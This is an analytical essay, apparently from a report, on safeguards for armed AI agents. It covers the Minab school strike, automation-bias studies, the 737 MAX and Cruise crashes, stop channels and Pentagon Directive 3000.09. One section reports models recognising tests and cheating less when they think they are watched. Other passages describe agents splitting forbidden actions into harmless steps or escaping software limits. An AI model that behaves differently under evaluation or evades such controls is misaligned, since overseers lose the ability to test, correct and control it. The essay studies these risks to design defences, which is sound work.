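An intelligence report wrongly described a ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme because a chatbot had misidentified it, according to the CNN story excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials discovered the error only when they looked more closely at the report just before the operation, with armed personnel preparing to board and military aircraft already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said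 it "almost started a war".

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's account of how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, queried it using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

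Keating points out that CNN's account does not establish how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials found the error. The chatbot may have invented a fact, misread a document or drawn a bad inference from good information. It is also unclear whether the analyst checked the answer. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound.

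Keating describes the episode as an apparent textbook case of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily and overlook problems it has not flagged. That may be true of the analyst, but it is a less convincing explanation for the officials who planned the boarding, because they may not have known that AI was involved. They had a document in a familiar format from a colleague, and such documents are usually reliable. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

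Human review worked in this case, though very late, because somebody went back to the underlying intelligence. A report that marked which statements came from a chatbot and linked each one to its source would have made that check possible days earlier. But Schuler notes that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the output. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that even if only people can order a nuclear launch, AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decision.

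### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It hit at around 10:45 a.m., according to an Iranian governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nobody caught the error before the strike. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, an Associated Press report.

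There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible, although by late September its military had not officially accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg's coverage, reports that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

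Several news organisations, drawing on officials and satellite pictures, also agree that the targeting data was out of date. The school building once belonged to the military base next door. A New York Times analysis found that the two were fenced off from each other sometime between 2013 and 2016, so some of the data was roughly ten years old, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). By 2018, satellite pictures showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

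One analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without anyone updating the database. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Sgourdou (2026), writing for HuffPost Greece, reports a more serious allegation, made by CNN in July, that US personnel had ignored warnings about old data. Better connections between databases would help if nobody received the warning, but they would not have saved the school if people received it and went ahead.

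AI's role is much less certain. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources. US commanders used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. According to Harding (2026) in *AI at war in Iran*, Cooper said that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that a human always made the final decision.

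Defense One (2026) argues that Maven let planners move from generating targets to selecting them faster than people could validate each step. Bloomberg's September investigation partly supports this. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that staff had condensed hours of checking into minutes, and some had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline overstates AI's role. The officials listed reliance on AI as one of three causes, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

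Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign as blaming the analysts who built the target lists. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Accounts also conflict over the role of Claude, which was built into Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Forecast International considers one published description of Claude's role inaccurate.

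Public evidence indicates that the false record was the underlying cause of the error, and that the speed AI made possible may have removed a chance to catch it. Nobody has shown that Maven put the school on the list. Human reviewers working at an ordinary pace had also missed the mistake for years, so an extra hour that day might not have helped unless somebody had used it to look at a recent picture.

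The people most likely to catch such an error were on Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon had cut that team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. US procedure also includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

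After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Planners also use more public information and refresh their targets more carefully before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an error it flags stays there until a person fixes it.

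The Pentagon's investigation may settle some of these questions. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded its findings in July. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would be published after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

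In both the ship and the school cases, AI advised people and no agent acted alone. The cases are good evidence that an error from a machine or a database can get past a human decision-maker, but they don't show how often autonomous agents err or how well officers would judge an agent's request to fire. Both cases also became public because something went badly wrong, and reviewers may catch many errors that the press never reports.

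### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory studies can count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that announced important events and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, but the aid was occasionally wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

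The aid could still be useful despite these numbers. If students responded to every event it announced and to 59% of those it missed, they would respond to more events with the aid than without it, as long as it announced more than about 93% of all events. Automation bias is most harmful when people trust a mediocre system as if it were an excellent one.

Professional experience does not remove the effect. In a related simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found similar errors among 25 airline pilots. Telling pilots they would have to account for their decisions made no measurable difference, but those who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. An army may therefore gain little if it only adds a requirement for a reviewer's signature.

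*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would defer to a robot in a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or allies, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. In the larger of two experiments, people reversed their choice about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. Deferring was more reasonable than it looks, because the brief images left participants unsure of their own memory, but an officer with ten seconds and a poor picture is in much the same position.

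People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task in a national security context. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests a short introductory course could make reviewers worse, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

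The participants in these studies were students, airline pilots and members of the public. Serving officers have more training for such decisions, but they also work under orders, in danger and often without sleep, so their error rates could be higher or lower.

### Why most alerts can be false

When real targets are rare, even an unbiased reviewer can face mostly false alerts. Suppose a surveillance system watches 100,000 radar tracks, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile, and raises an alert for 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. It will raise 99 alerts for the 100 hostile tracks and 999 for the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, will be correct.

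The chance that an alert from a "99% accurate" system is true depends on the *base rate*, the share of all tracks that are hostile. Depending on the base rate, the share of the same system's alerts that are correct can be anything from 1% to more than 90%. People often ignore the base rate and assume that an alert is 99% likely to be true.

The last column of the table adds a reviewer who uses independent information, approves 90% of the real targets and rejects 90% of the false ones.

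| Hostile share of all tracks | Alerts that are right | Approved attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 8% |

At 1 in 1,000, this reviewer prevents about 900 wrongful attacks but still approves about 100, along with 89 correct ones. If the reviewer accepts two-thirds of alerts unchecked and checks the rest, wrongful attacks rise to about 700, and only 12% of approved attacks are correct. If the reviewer sees only the system's own data and always agrees, that share is 9%, the same as with no reviewer.

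Reviewers who see ten false alerts for every real one may also learn to reject every alert. They would be right 91% of the time but would dismiss every hostile track that the system found. Human approval also cannot catch hostile tracks that the system misses, because reviewers see only its alerts. In this example, the system fails to flag one of the 100 hostile tracks.

### When people are the weaker check

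People misidentify targets even when no AI is involved. In December 2024, the USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US jet and, within about a minute, fired at a second friendly jet and missed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning from outside the ship came when a legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had treated as an incoming missile. Even after that warning, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the Navy investigation that Air Force Times quotes.

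Software may be better than people at some of this checking. Semafor's sources argue that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error, which came from people missing subtle changes. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. A program can repeat that comparison without fatigue for 13,000 targets, roughly the number US forces struck in the war's first 38 days. The comparison would also give the reviewer information from outside the military database.

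It is unclear whether AI has reduced harm overall. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Those figures are for an older version, and newer models may do much better. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the technology was introduced, but a change in the number of strikes or the rules for them could also have caused the rise.

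Some defences leave little or no time for approval. If a ship first detects a sea-skimming missile 30 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second, the crew has 100 seconds before impact. At 900 metres per second, it has about 33. The interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile, so a crew that spends 20 seconds confirming each shot may lose the ship. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of real threats does little damage in the bridge example but could let one missile in ten through to the ship.

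Commanders can instead give approval in advance, by deciding when the defence is on, which area it covers and what it may shoot at. If the crew switches on automatic fire only during an attack and keeps friendly aircraft out of the area, perhaps 1 track in 10 will be hostile instead of 1 in 1,000, which raises the share of correct alerts in the example from 9% to 92%. But a commander who approves a whole class of actions cannot catch a mistake in any one of them. If a friendly jet strays into the area, the system may fire on it.

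### What approval can catch in each category

Human approval catches a system fault when the reviewer has evidence from a source other than the system. The officer with a scout near the road can prevent a strike on the tractor, but the planners who relied on the Minab database had no such independent check. Approval is least reliable when real targets are rare, because even careful reviewers then approve many false ones.

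The best reviewer for an unintended directive is the person who gave the order, because they know best what they meant. As with a back-brief, the agent's request for approval has to describe the action in plain terms. A reviewer would probably refuse "log in to the town's traffic cameras with a password found in a maintenance file" but might approve the same action described as "restore video coverage". An agent can also divide a forbidden action into steps that each look harmless, so a reviewer needs to see the whole plan as well as the next step.

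Human approval can prevent loss of control if the agent must wait for an answer before every dangerous action and treats silence as a refusal. But it has no effect on a missile already in flight, or on an agent that finds a way to act without asking. A reviewer who approves every request has already lost control in the passive sense, even though the records show that a human approved each one.

An army can find out whether this has happened by mixing false requests into the real ones and ensuring that approving a false one cannot fire the weapon. If reviewers approve 40 of 100 false requests to attack known civilian vehicles, approval stops only about 60% of such errors under those conditions. The reviewers must not be able to tell which requests are tests, or they will check those carefully and continue to approve the others without checking them.

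## Which safeguards work against which cause

Human approval catches some errors of every kind, but too few for an army to rely on it alone. The table compares it with seven other safeguards for an armed agent such as the drone at the bridge. The ratings are judgements based on how each safeguard works and where it has failed, not measurements. In the last column, a safeguard rates highly if it helps people keep or regain the ability to correct the agent.

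| Safeguard | System fault | Unintended directive | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse redundancy | Strong: different sensors seldom fail in the same way | Weak: every unit receives the same bad order | Partial: a second radio link may survive when the first fails |
| Testing | Strong, but only for conditions the testers include | Partial: finds common misreadings but not every wording | Partial: drills expose a dead stop channel, but an agent may behave differently in a drill |
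| Authentication | Weak: a genuine order does not mend a camera | Partial: blocks forged orders but not misread ones | Partial: keeps enemies off the command channel but can lock out the owner |
| Read-back and back-brief | Weak: a clear plan can rest on a false label | Strong against misreadings, if there is time | Weak: they come before the action, not during it |
| Permission limits | Partial: a fault cannot use powers the agent lacks | Strong: a planted order cannot use them either | Partial: they leave the agent fewer ways around a correction |
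| Stop command | Partial: limits the damage once somebody notices the fault | Partial: somebody still has to notice the wrong order | Strong, if it bypasses the agent |
| Human approval | Partial: the reviewer needs evidence from outside the system | Partial: works best when the person who gave the order reviews the plan | Partial: holds the agent until someone answers, but cannot recall a missile |
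| Physical limits | Partial: cap the damage but allow the first error | Partial: cap the damage whatever the order was | Strong: an empty tank stops an agent that ignores recalls |

Redundancy is rated weak against bad orders, even though backups usually make a machine more dependable. Three copies of one model will probably all read "keep the bridge clear" in the same way and turn the ambulances back, and their unanimous vote makes the mistake look well supported. Two different models are more useful because they may disagree about an ambiguous order. Suppose both read 100 orders and misread the same ten in the same way, and each misreads ten others that the other model reads correctly. Comparing their plans would flag 20 orders for the officer to clarify, but the ten shared mistakes would still get through.

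A stop command is rated only partly effective against system faults because someone has to recognise the fault before using the command. The two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed, killing 346 people, both had a working cutoff.

### The 737 MAX, link by link

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The *Final Committee Report*, written in 2020 by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the same software played a critical part in both crashes.

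That software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. It read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger, repositioned engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions.

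The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated. The standard installation test would have revealed this, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, FAA (2020), but investigators could not establish that anyone had carried out the test properly. Testing could therefore have stopped this sequence of events at the start. It would not have helped the Ethiopian aircraft, whose sensor began giving false readings only after a normal take-off.

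Redundancy could have kept a faulty sensor from activating MCAS in both accidents. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which is wrong, but MCAS could have stayed off when they disagreed and left the flying to the pilots. Boeing's revised software uses both sensors. This safeguard could still fail if both sensors had the same fault, for example if one workshop miscalibrated them by the same amount.

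A limit on what MCAS could do would have interrupted the events leading to the crash even if nobody had noticed that the sensor reading was false. MCAS reset whenever the pilots raised the nose with an electric switch and then released the switch. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. The cycle repeated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The revised software acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it stops while the pilots can still hold the nose up.

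This link also falls partly into a second category. The sensor reading was false, which makes it a system fault. But the pilots released the switch because they had finished a correction, and the software treated the release as a signal that it could start again. The release was arguably an unintended directive, although people wouldn't normally call letting go of a switch an order.

The last step was the pilots' attempt to regain control. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat recognised the problem and told them to turn off electrical power to the stabilizer with two cutout switches. They landed safely, so the system fault did not lead to loss of control. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn from it that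 the switches had worked. An alert that the two sensors disagreed might also have helped, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, but some people still blamed the pilots. The successful flight is some evidence for that view because it shows that a crew could stop MCAS, but that crew had a third pilot with no other duties. Courthouse News reported that pilots in Boeing's own tests took more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, while federal guidance assumed four.

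After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came four months later. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report of April 2019 recorded that this crew did use the cutout switches but could not then move the stabilizer by hand. Cutting the power prevented further commands but did not undo the earlier ones. The crew apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

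The FAA then required that safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure. Its review with Boeing also found a remote possibility that a flight computer could fail and move the stabilizer without any sensor error. Repairing only the sensor link would have left that danger in place. Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts down stabilizer commands caused by such a failure.

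The two strongest safeguards in this case would have been a second sensor and a limit on MCAS, because either could have prevented both crashes without the pilots having to diagnose anything. The cutout switches were worth having and saved one flight, but they were a poor substitute for the other two safeguards.

### A car that did harm by pulling over

MCAS was meant to make the aircraft safer, and a safety function also caused some of the worst harm in the Cruise robotaxi accident. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next.

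| Time after the taxi hit the pedestrian | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registered a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 seconds | It came to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | It set off again to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connected and saw that it was already moving |
| 8.8 seconds | It stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

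The taxi pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk in that state need not be the lowest possible. The taxi could have travelled up to 100 feet, but a slipping wheel triggered a mode that slowed it to a halt. It never recognised that a person was trapped, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

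The commissioned investigation found no failed hardware or software, so the incident was a functional insufficiency. It probably also involved loss of control, because the remote staff had at most a few seconds between seeing the problem and the final stop. The taxi had paused for only a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to intervene.

Pulling over is often safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. Here it was dangerous because the car had lost track of the pedestrian. Staying still required much less information about the surroundings. A machine that has just misjudged its surroundings is poorly equipped to choose a safe state that depends on judging them correctly.

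The simplest remedy was for the car to pause after the collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving again could have avoided the dragging entirely. Robotaxis that stopped in the road had already blocked traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the design. But pausing after collisions would block little traffic. If a fleet had 1,000 minor collisions a year and each car waited 30 seconds, the cars would block lanes for a total of just over eight hours. The rule would have to be different for a car on a railway crossing.

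### Safe states in the air, at sea and on a network

A separate cutoff can make an armed aircraft's weapon safe, but the aircraft cannot stop where it is, and what it should do next depends on the fault. If a drone's camera has failed, returning to base is sensible. If it has lost its position fix, trying to return could take a loaded weapon over friendly troops, so climbing and circling would be safer for as long as the fuel lasts. The 737's cutout switches returned control of the stabilizer to the crew on board, but a drone whose radio has failed has nobody to take over, so its designers have to decide in advance how the flight should end.

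A ship that stops its engines in a two-knot current drifts a kilometre in about 16 minutes, perhaps towards rocks or into a shipping lane. As with the drone boat that stalled off California, stopping is safe only if other vessels keep clear. A better safe state for an uncrewed ship might be to slow down, warn nearby vessels and hold its position, or to anchor in shallow water. As for weapons, a patrol vessel can cut its firing circuit with little risk, but a warship that shuts down its missile defences during an attack may lose its crew.

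Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave a computer network unsafe. If the agent has deleted an old firewall rule but not yet written the new one, the network stays open. Other programs the agent has started may also keep running. For changes inside their own network, an agent's designers could borrow a method from database engineers, who group changes into a transaction that either finishes completely or leaves the data as it was. But nobody can reverse a message the agent has sent or an attack it has made on someone else's machine.

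A more complete safe state for a network agent would suspend the agent and everything it started, cancel its logins, undo unfinished changes and preserve the records. The people in charge may also have to stop using similar agents while they look for the cause. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after agents in one of its tests took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. A test laboratory can wait for weeks, but an army whose agent is defending a network under attack would need people or simpler software ready to take its place.

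### When one safeguard weakens another

A stop channel lets an army's operators halt its AI agents, but an enemy who captures the channel can disarm the force. If there are two channels, designers must decide what should happen when only one carries a stop order. Suppose each channel gets a genuine order through 95% of the time and produces a false one on 1 day in 1,000, and the two fail independently. If an order on either channel is enough, a genuine order works 99.75% of the time, but false stops occur on about 1 day in 500. Requiring both channels cuts false stops to 1 day in 1,000,000, but a genuine order then fails almost 10% of the time.

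| Rule | Genuine stop orders that work | False stops | To force a stop, an enemy must | To prevent a stop, an enemy must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either channel can stop the agent | 99.75% | About 1 day in 500 | Forge one signal | Jam both channels |
| Both channels must agree | About 90% | 1 day in 1,000,000 | Forge both signals | Jam one channel |

The bridge drone should stop on either signal, because leaving the bridge unguarded for ten minutes is usually better than having a drone nobody can recall. An air-defence battery may need to receive both signals before it stops, because an enemy could time a false stop order to match a missile attack. The army then has to accept that about one in ten genuine stop orders will fail at the first attempt.

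Authentication creates the same conflict, because it also blocks a genuine recall from an officer whose radio has the wrong key. One solution is to require less proof for a stop than for a restart. A forged stop would then delay the army, but the enemy could not use the same weakness to make the drone fire.

Waiting for a person to confirm an action does little harm after a minor road collision but is dangerous when a missile is seconds away. The same agent may face both urgent and less urgent situations, so designers could give it a slow mode that waits for confirmation and a fast mode that acts without it. But people may misunderstand each added mode, as they did the Patriot missile system's automatic mode near Karbala in 2003.

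Adding safeguards also makes a system more complicated. UNIDIR argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a problem in one part directly affects the next. It cites the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, all of which had several layers of backup. Barrett and colleagues add that harm can arise even when every component behaves as intended, which is close to what happened with MCAS after it received a false reading.

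Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable over a long enough period, but that fact gives little guidance. Airliners are such systems, and decades of work have made crashes rare. It is more useful to check what a new safeguard will do when its information is wrong. MCAS moved the stabilizer and the Cruise taxi's safeguard made the car drive off, so a mistake by either could injure people. A switch that can only cut power to a weapon can do harm in far fewer ways.

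### When an agent suspects a test

Testing relies on a machine behaving in use as it did in the test. Unlike a camera, an agent built on a language model can detect signs of a test and act differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Suppose a drone makes 30,000 passes over a mock bridge without an error. By the 3/*n* rule, its error rate should be below about 1 in 10,000. But if it recognises nine passes in ten as tests and is more careful on those, only the other 3,000 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000. The testers would not know which passes the drone had recognised, so they could not calculate the correct bound.

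An agent that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests with the same models in comparable real use at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured raised its score substantially if the description was correct and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong.

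In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding fairly well, although it seems at first to contradict it, because the line also hinted at what the testers were looking for. The experiment covered a single task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

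Test awareness can therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so testers cannot correct for it by lowering every score. Developers also do not always report the size of the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit records for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

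A military test contains many clues, such as plywood vehicles, a familiar training range and no real radio traffic. A model that only labels pictures is unlikely to infer from them that it is being tested, but a language model that plans the mission might. Testers can hide some clues by building tests from records of real patrols. They can also compare test results with behaviour in the field, as OpenAI has begun to do. But collecting field evidence on a weapon means using it before the evidence is complete, so some protection has to come from safeguards that work the same way whether or not the agent suspects a test.

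### Limits on area, time, fuel and ammunition

Physical limits work even against causes that nobody has thought of, because nobody has to predict the error, notice it or send a message. A drone with two missiles cannot make three attacks, whether the error comes from a cracked lens, a forged order or a dead receiver. The limit on MCAS has the same advantage, because it leaves the pilots able to fly the aircraft whatever made the software act.

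Limiting a drone's fuel reduces the area it can reach if it ignores its recall, but it also means more flights are needed to do the same job. Suppose the bridge drone flies at 100 km/h and carries enough fuel for 30 minutes. If it ignores its recall and flies in a straight line, it can reach anything within 50 km, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. With fuel for 12 minutes, it can reach only 20 km, which reduces the area by 84%. But if the base is 5 km from the bridge, the drone spends six minutes travelling there and back. Its time over the bridge falls from 24 minutes to six, so a continuous watch takes four times as many flights, each with a take-off and landing that could go wrong.

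The other limits have similar drawbacks. If the drone carries two missiles instead of six, at least three carriers in an enemy column of five will get across. A short time limit may end a mission just before the target appears. A tight boundary keeps the drone away from the next town but also gives the enemy a safe place to wait outside it.

Some of these limits also depend on equipment or software that can fail or be misled. A boundary on a map works only if the drone's estimate of its own position is correct. An enemy who sends false satellite-navigation signals can move the drone across the line while its software still places it inside. A timer can fail, and a barrier around a network can be misconfigured, as in the break-ins that Anthropic investigated. Leaving out the cable, the fuel or the missile is more dependable than relying on software to stop the system from using them.

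Agents that operate on computer networks are restricted almost entirely by software limits, which are weaker than physical ones such as a fuel supply. An administrator can give an agent a login that expires after an hour, a cap on how many machines it may change, or a fixed amount of computing time. These limits restrict an agent that makes an ordinary mistake, but an agent that finds another login or copies itself to another machine may get past all of them unless the network is physically isolated.

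Even a dependable limit on the number of missiles does not prevent the first wrongful attack, and one missile fired at a neighbouring country's soldiers could start a war. Limits on area work better against that danger, because a drone without enough fuel to reach the border cannot attack anyone far beyond it. The officer also has to count the missile's range, since the missile may travel farther than the drone can.

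A commander can object that these limits on fuel and weapons give an advantage to an enemy who does not use them. That objection is strong for air defence, where running out of interceptors may be fatal, and for long searches at sea. It is weaker for a patrol over one bridge, which needs little range and few weapons. The best limits closely match the mission's needs, so they remove range and firepower that the drone would rarely use. If a second bridge needs guarding, the officer can send another drone with its own small load instead of doubling the fuel and missiles on the first.

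## What military and civil rules require for each category

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already requires US weapon designers to build in some of these limits, including limits on time and area. It is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can choose their own targets.

### How Directive 3000.09 defines the problem

The directive is meant to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less damaging. The term covers any use of force, whatever the cause, that hits people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

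The directive also defines *failure* broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or any inability "to perform as intended or designed". The listed causes include coding errors, human error, lost communications, jamming, decoys, supply-chain tampering and unanticipated battlefield situations. The term therefore covers more than system faults. A drone that stops working as intended in low winter sun has failed under the directive, even though an engineer might not call it broken.

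Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, which rules out making a weapon safe by having it never fire. The directive gives no number for "acceptable" and leaves senior officials to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The table sorts the main requirements by the category they mostly address.

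| Requirement | Category | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | System fault | How many trials are enough |
| Retest after changes, and watch for changes in the surroundings | System fault | How large a change has to be |
| Show operators what they must do and what the system will do | Unintended directive | Whether the system has understood an order in ordinary language |
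| Protect the weapon against tampering and intrusion | Unintended directive, loss of control | Genuine orders that the system misreads |
| Finish an engagement within the intended time and area, or stop or ask | Unintended directive, loss of control | Orders with no end time |
| Give operators clear procedures for switching functions off | Loss of control | How quickly the system must respond |

The requirement to show operators what the system will do addresses the kind of confusion that occurred near Karbala in 2003, when crews readied a Patriot launcher without expecting it to fire. But it assumes that the system has a fixed set of modes, and an agent that writes its own plan may have no list of upcoming actions to show.

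### Testing and retesting

The testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it. Testers must examine the hardware and software, including their resistance to cyberattack, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". This requirement is the closest the directive comes to covering an agent that adds its own steps, such as the patrol drone that borrows a password when fog blocks its view.

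After initial operational testing, the services must collect data from the weapon and check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, testers must examine how it behaves in that state. Some changes may require retesting the whole system.

The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon's AI quickly, to correct bad behaviour or respond to a new decoy. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the need for a long test record. Suppose an army retrains the bridge drone's model once a month. Testers running one pass every ten minutes, day and night, would complete 4,320 passes in that month. Even if all of them were clean, the army could conclude from the 3/*n* rule only that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,400. During the seven months needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the model would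 change six times. Simulation, which the directive calls for whenever feasible, would be faster but gives weaker evidence.

### Ending an engagement

A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. This is a good rule for jamming because a drone whose radio link has failed cannot get that input and would have to stop.

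The rule helps less when an order has no end time. In the ceasefire example, the officer had told the drone to guard the bridge until recalled, so at 12:10 the drone had not exceeded any limit its designers could have programmed. The rule would have helped only if the officer had set an expiry time.

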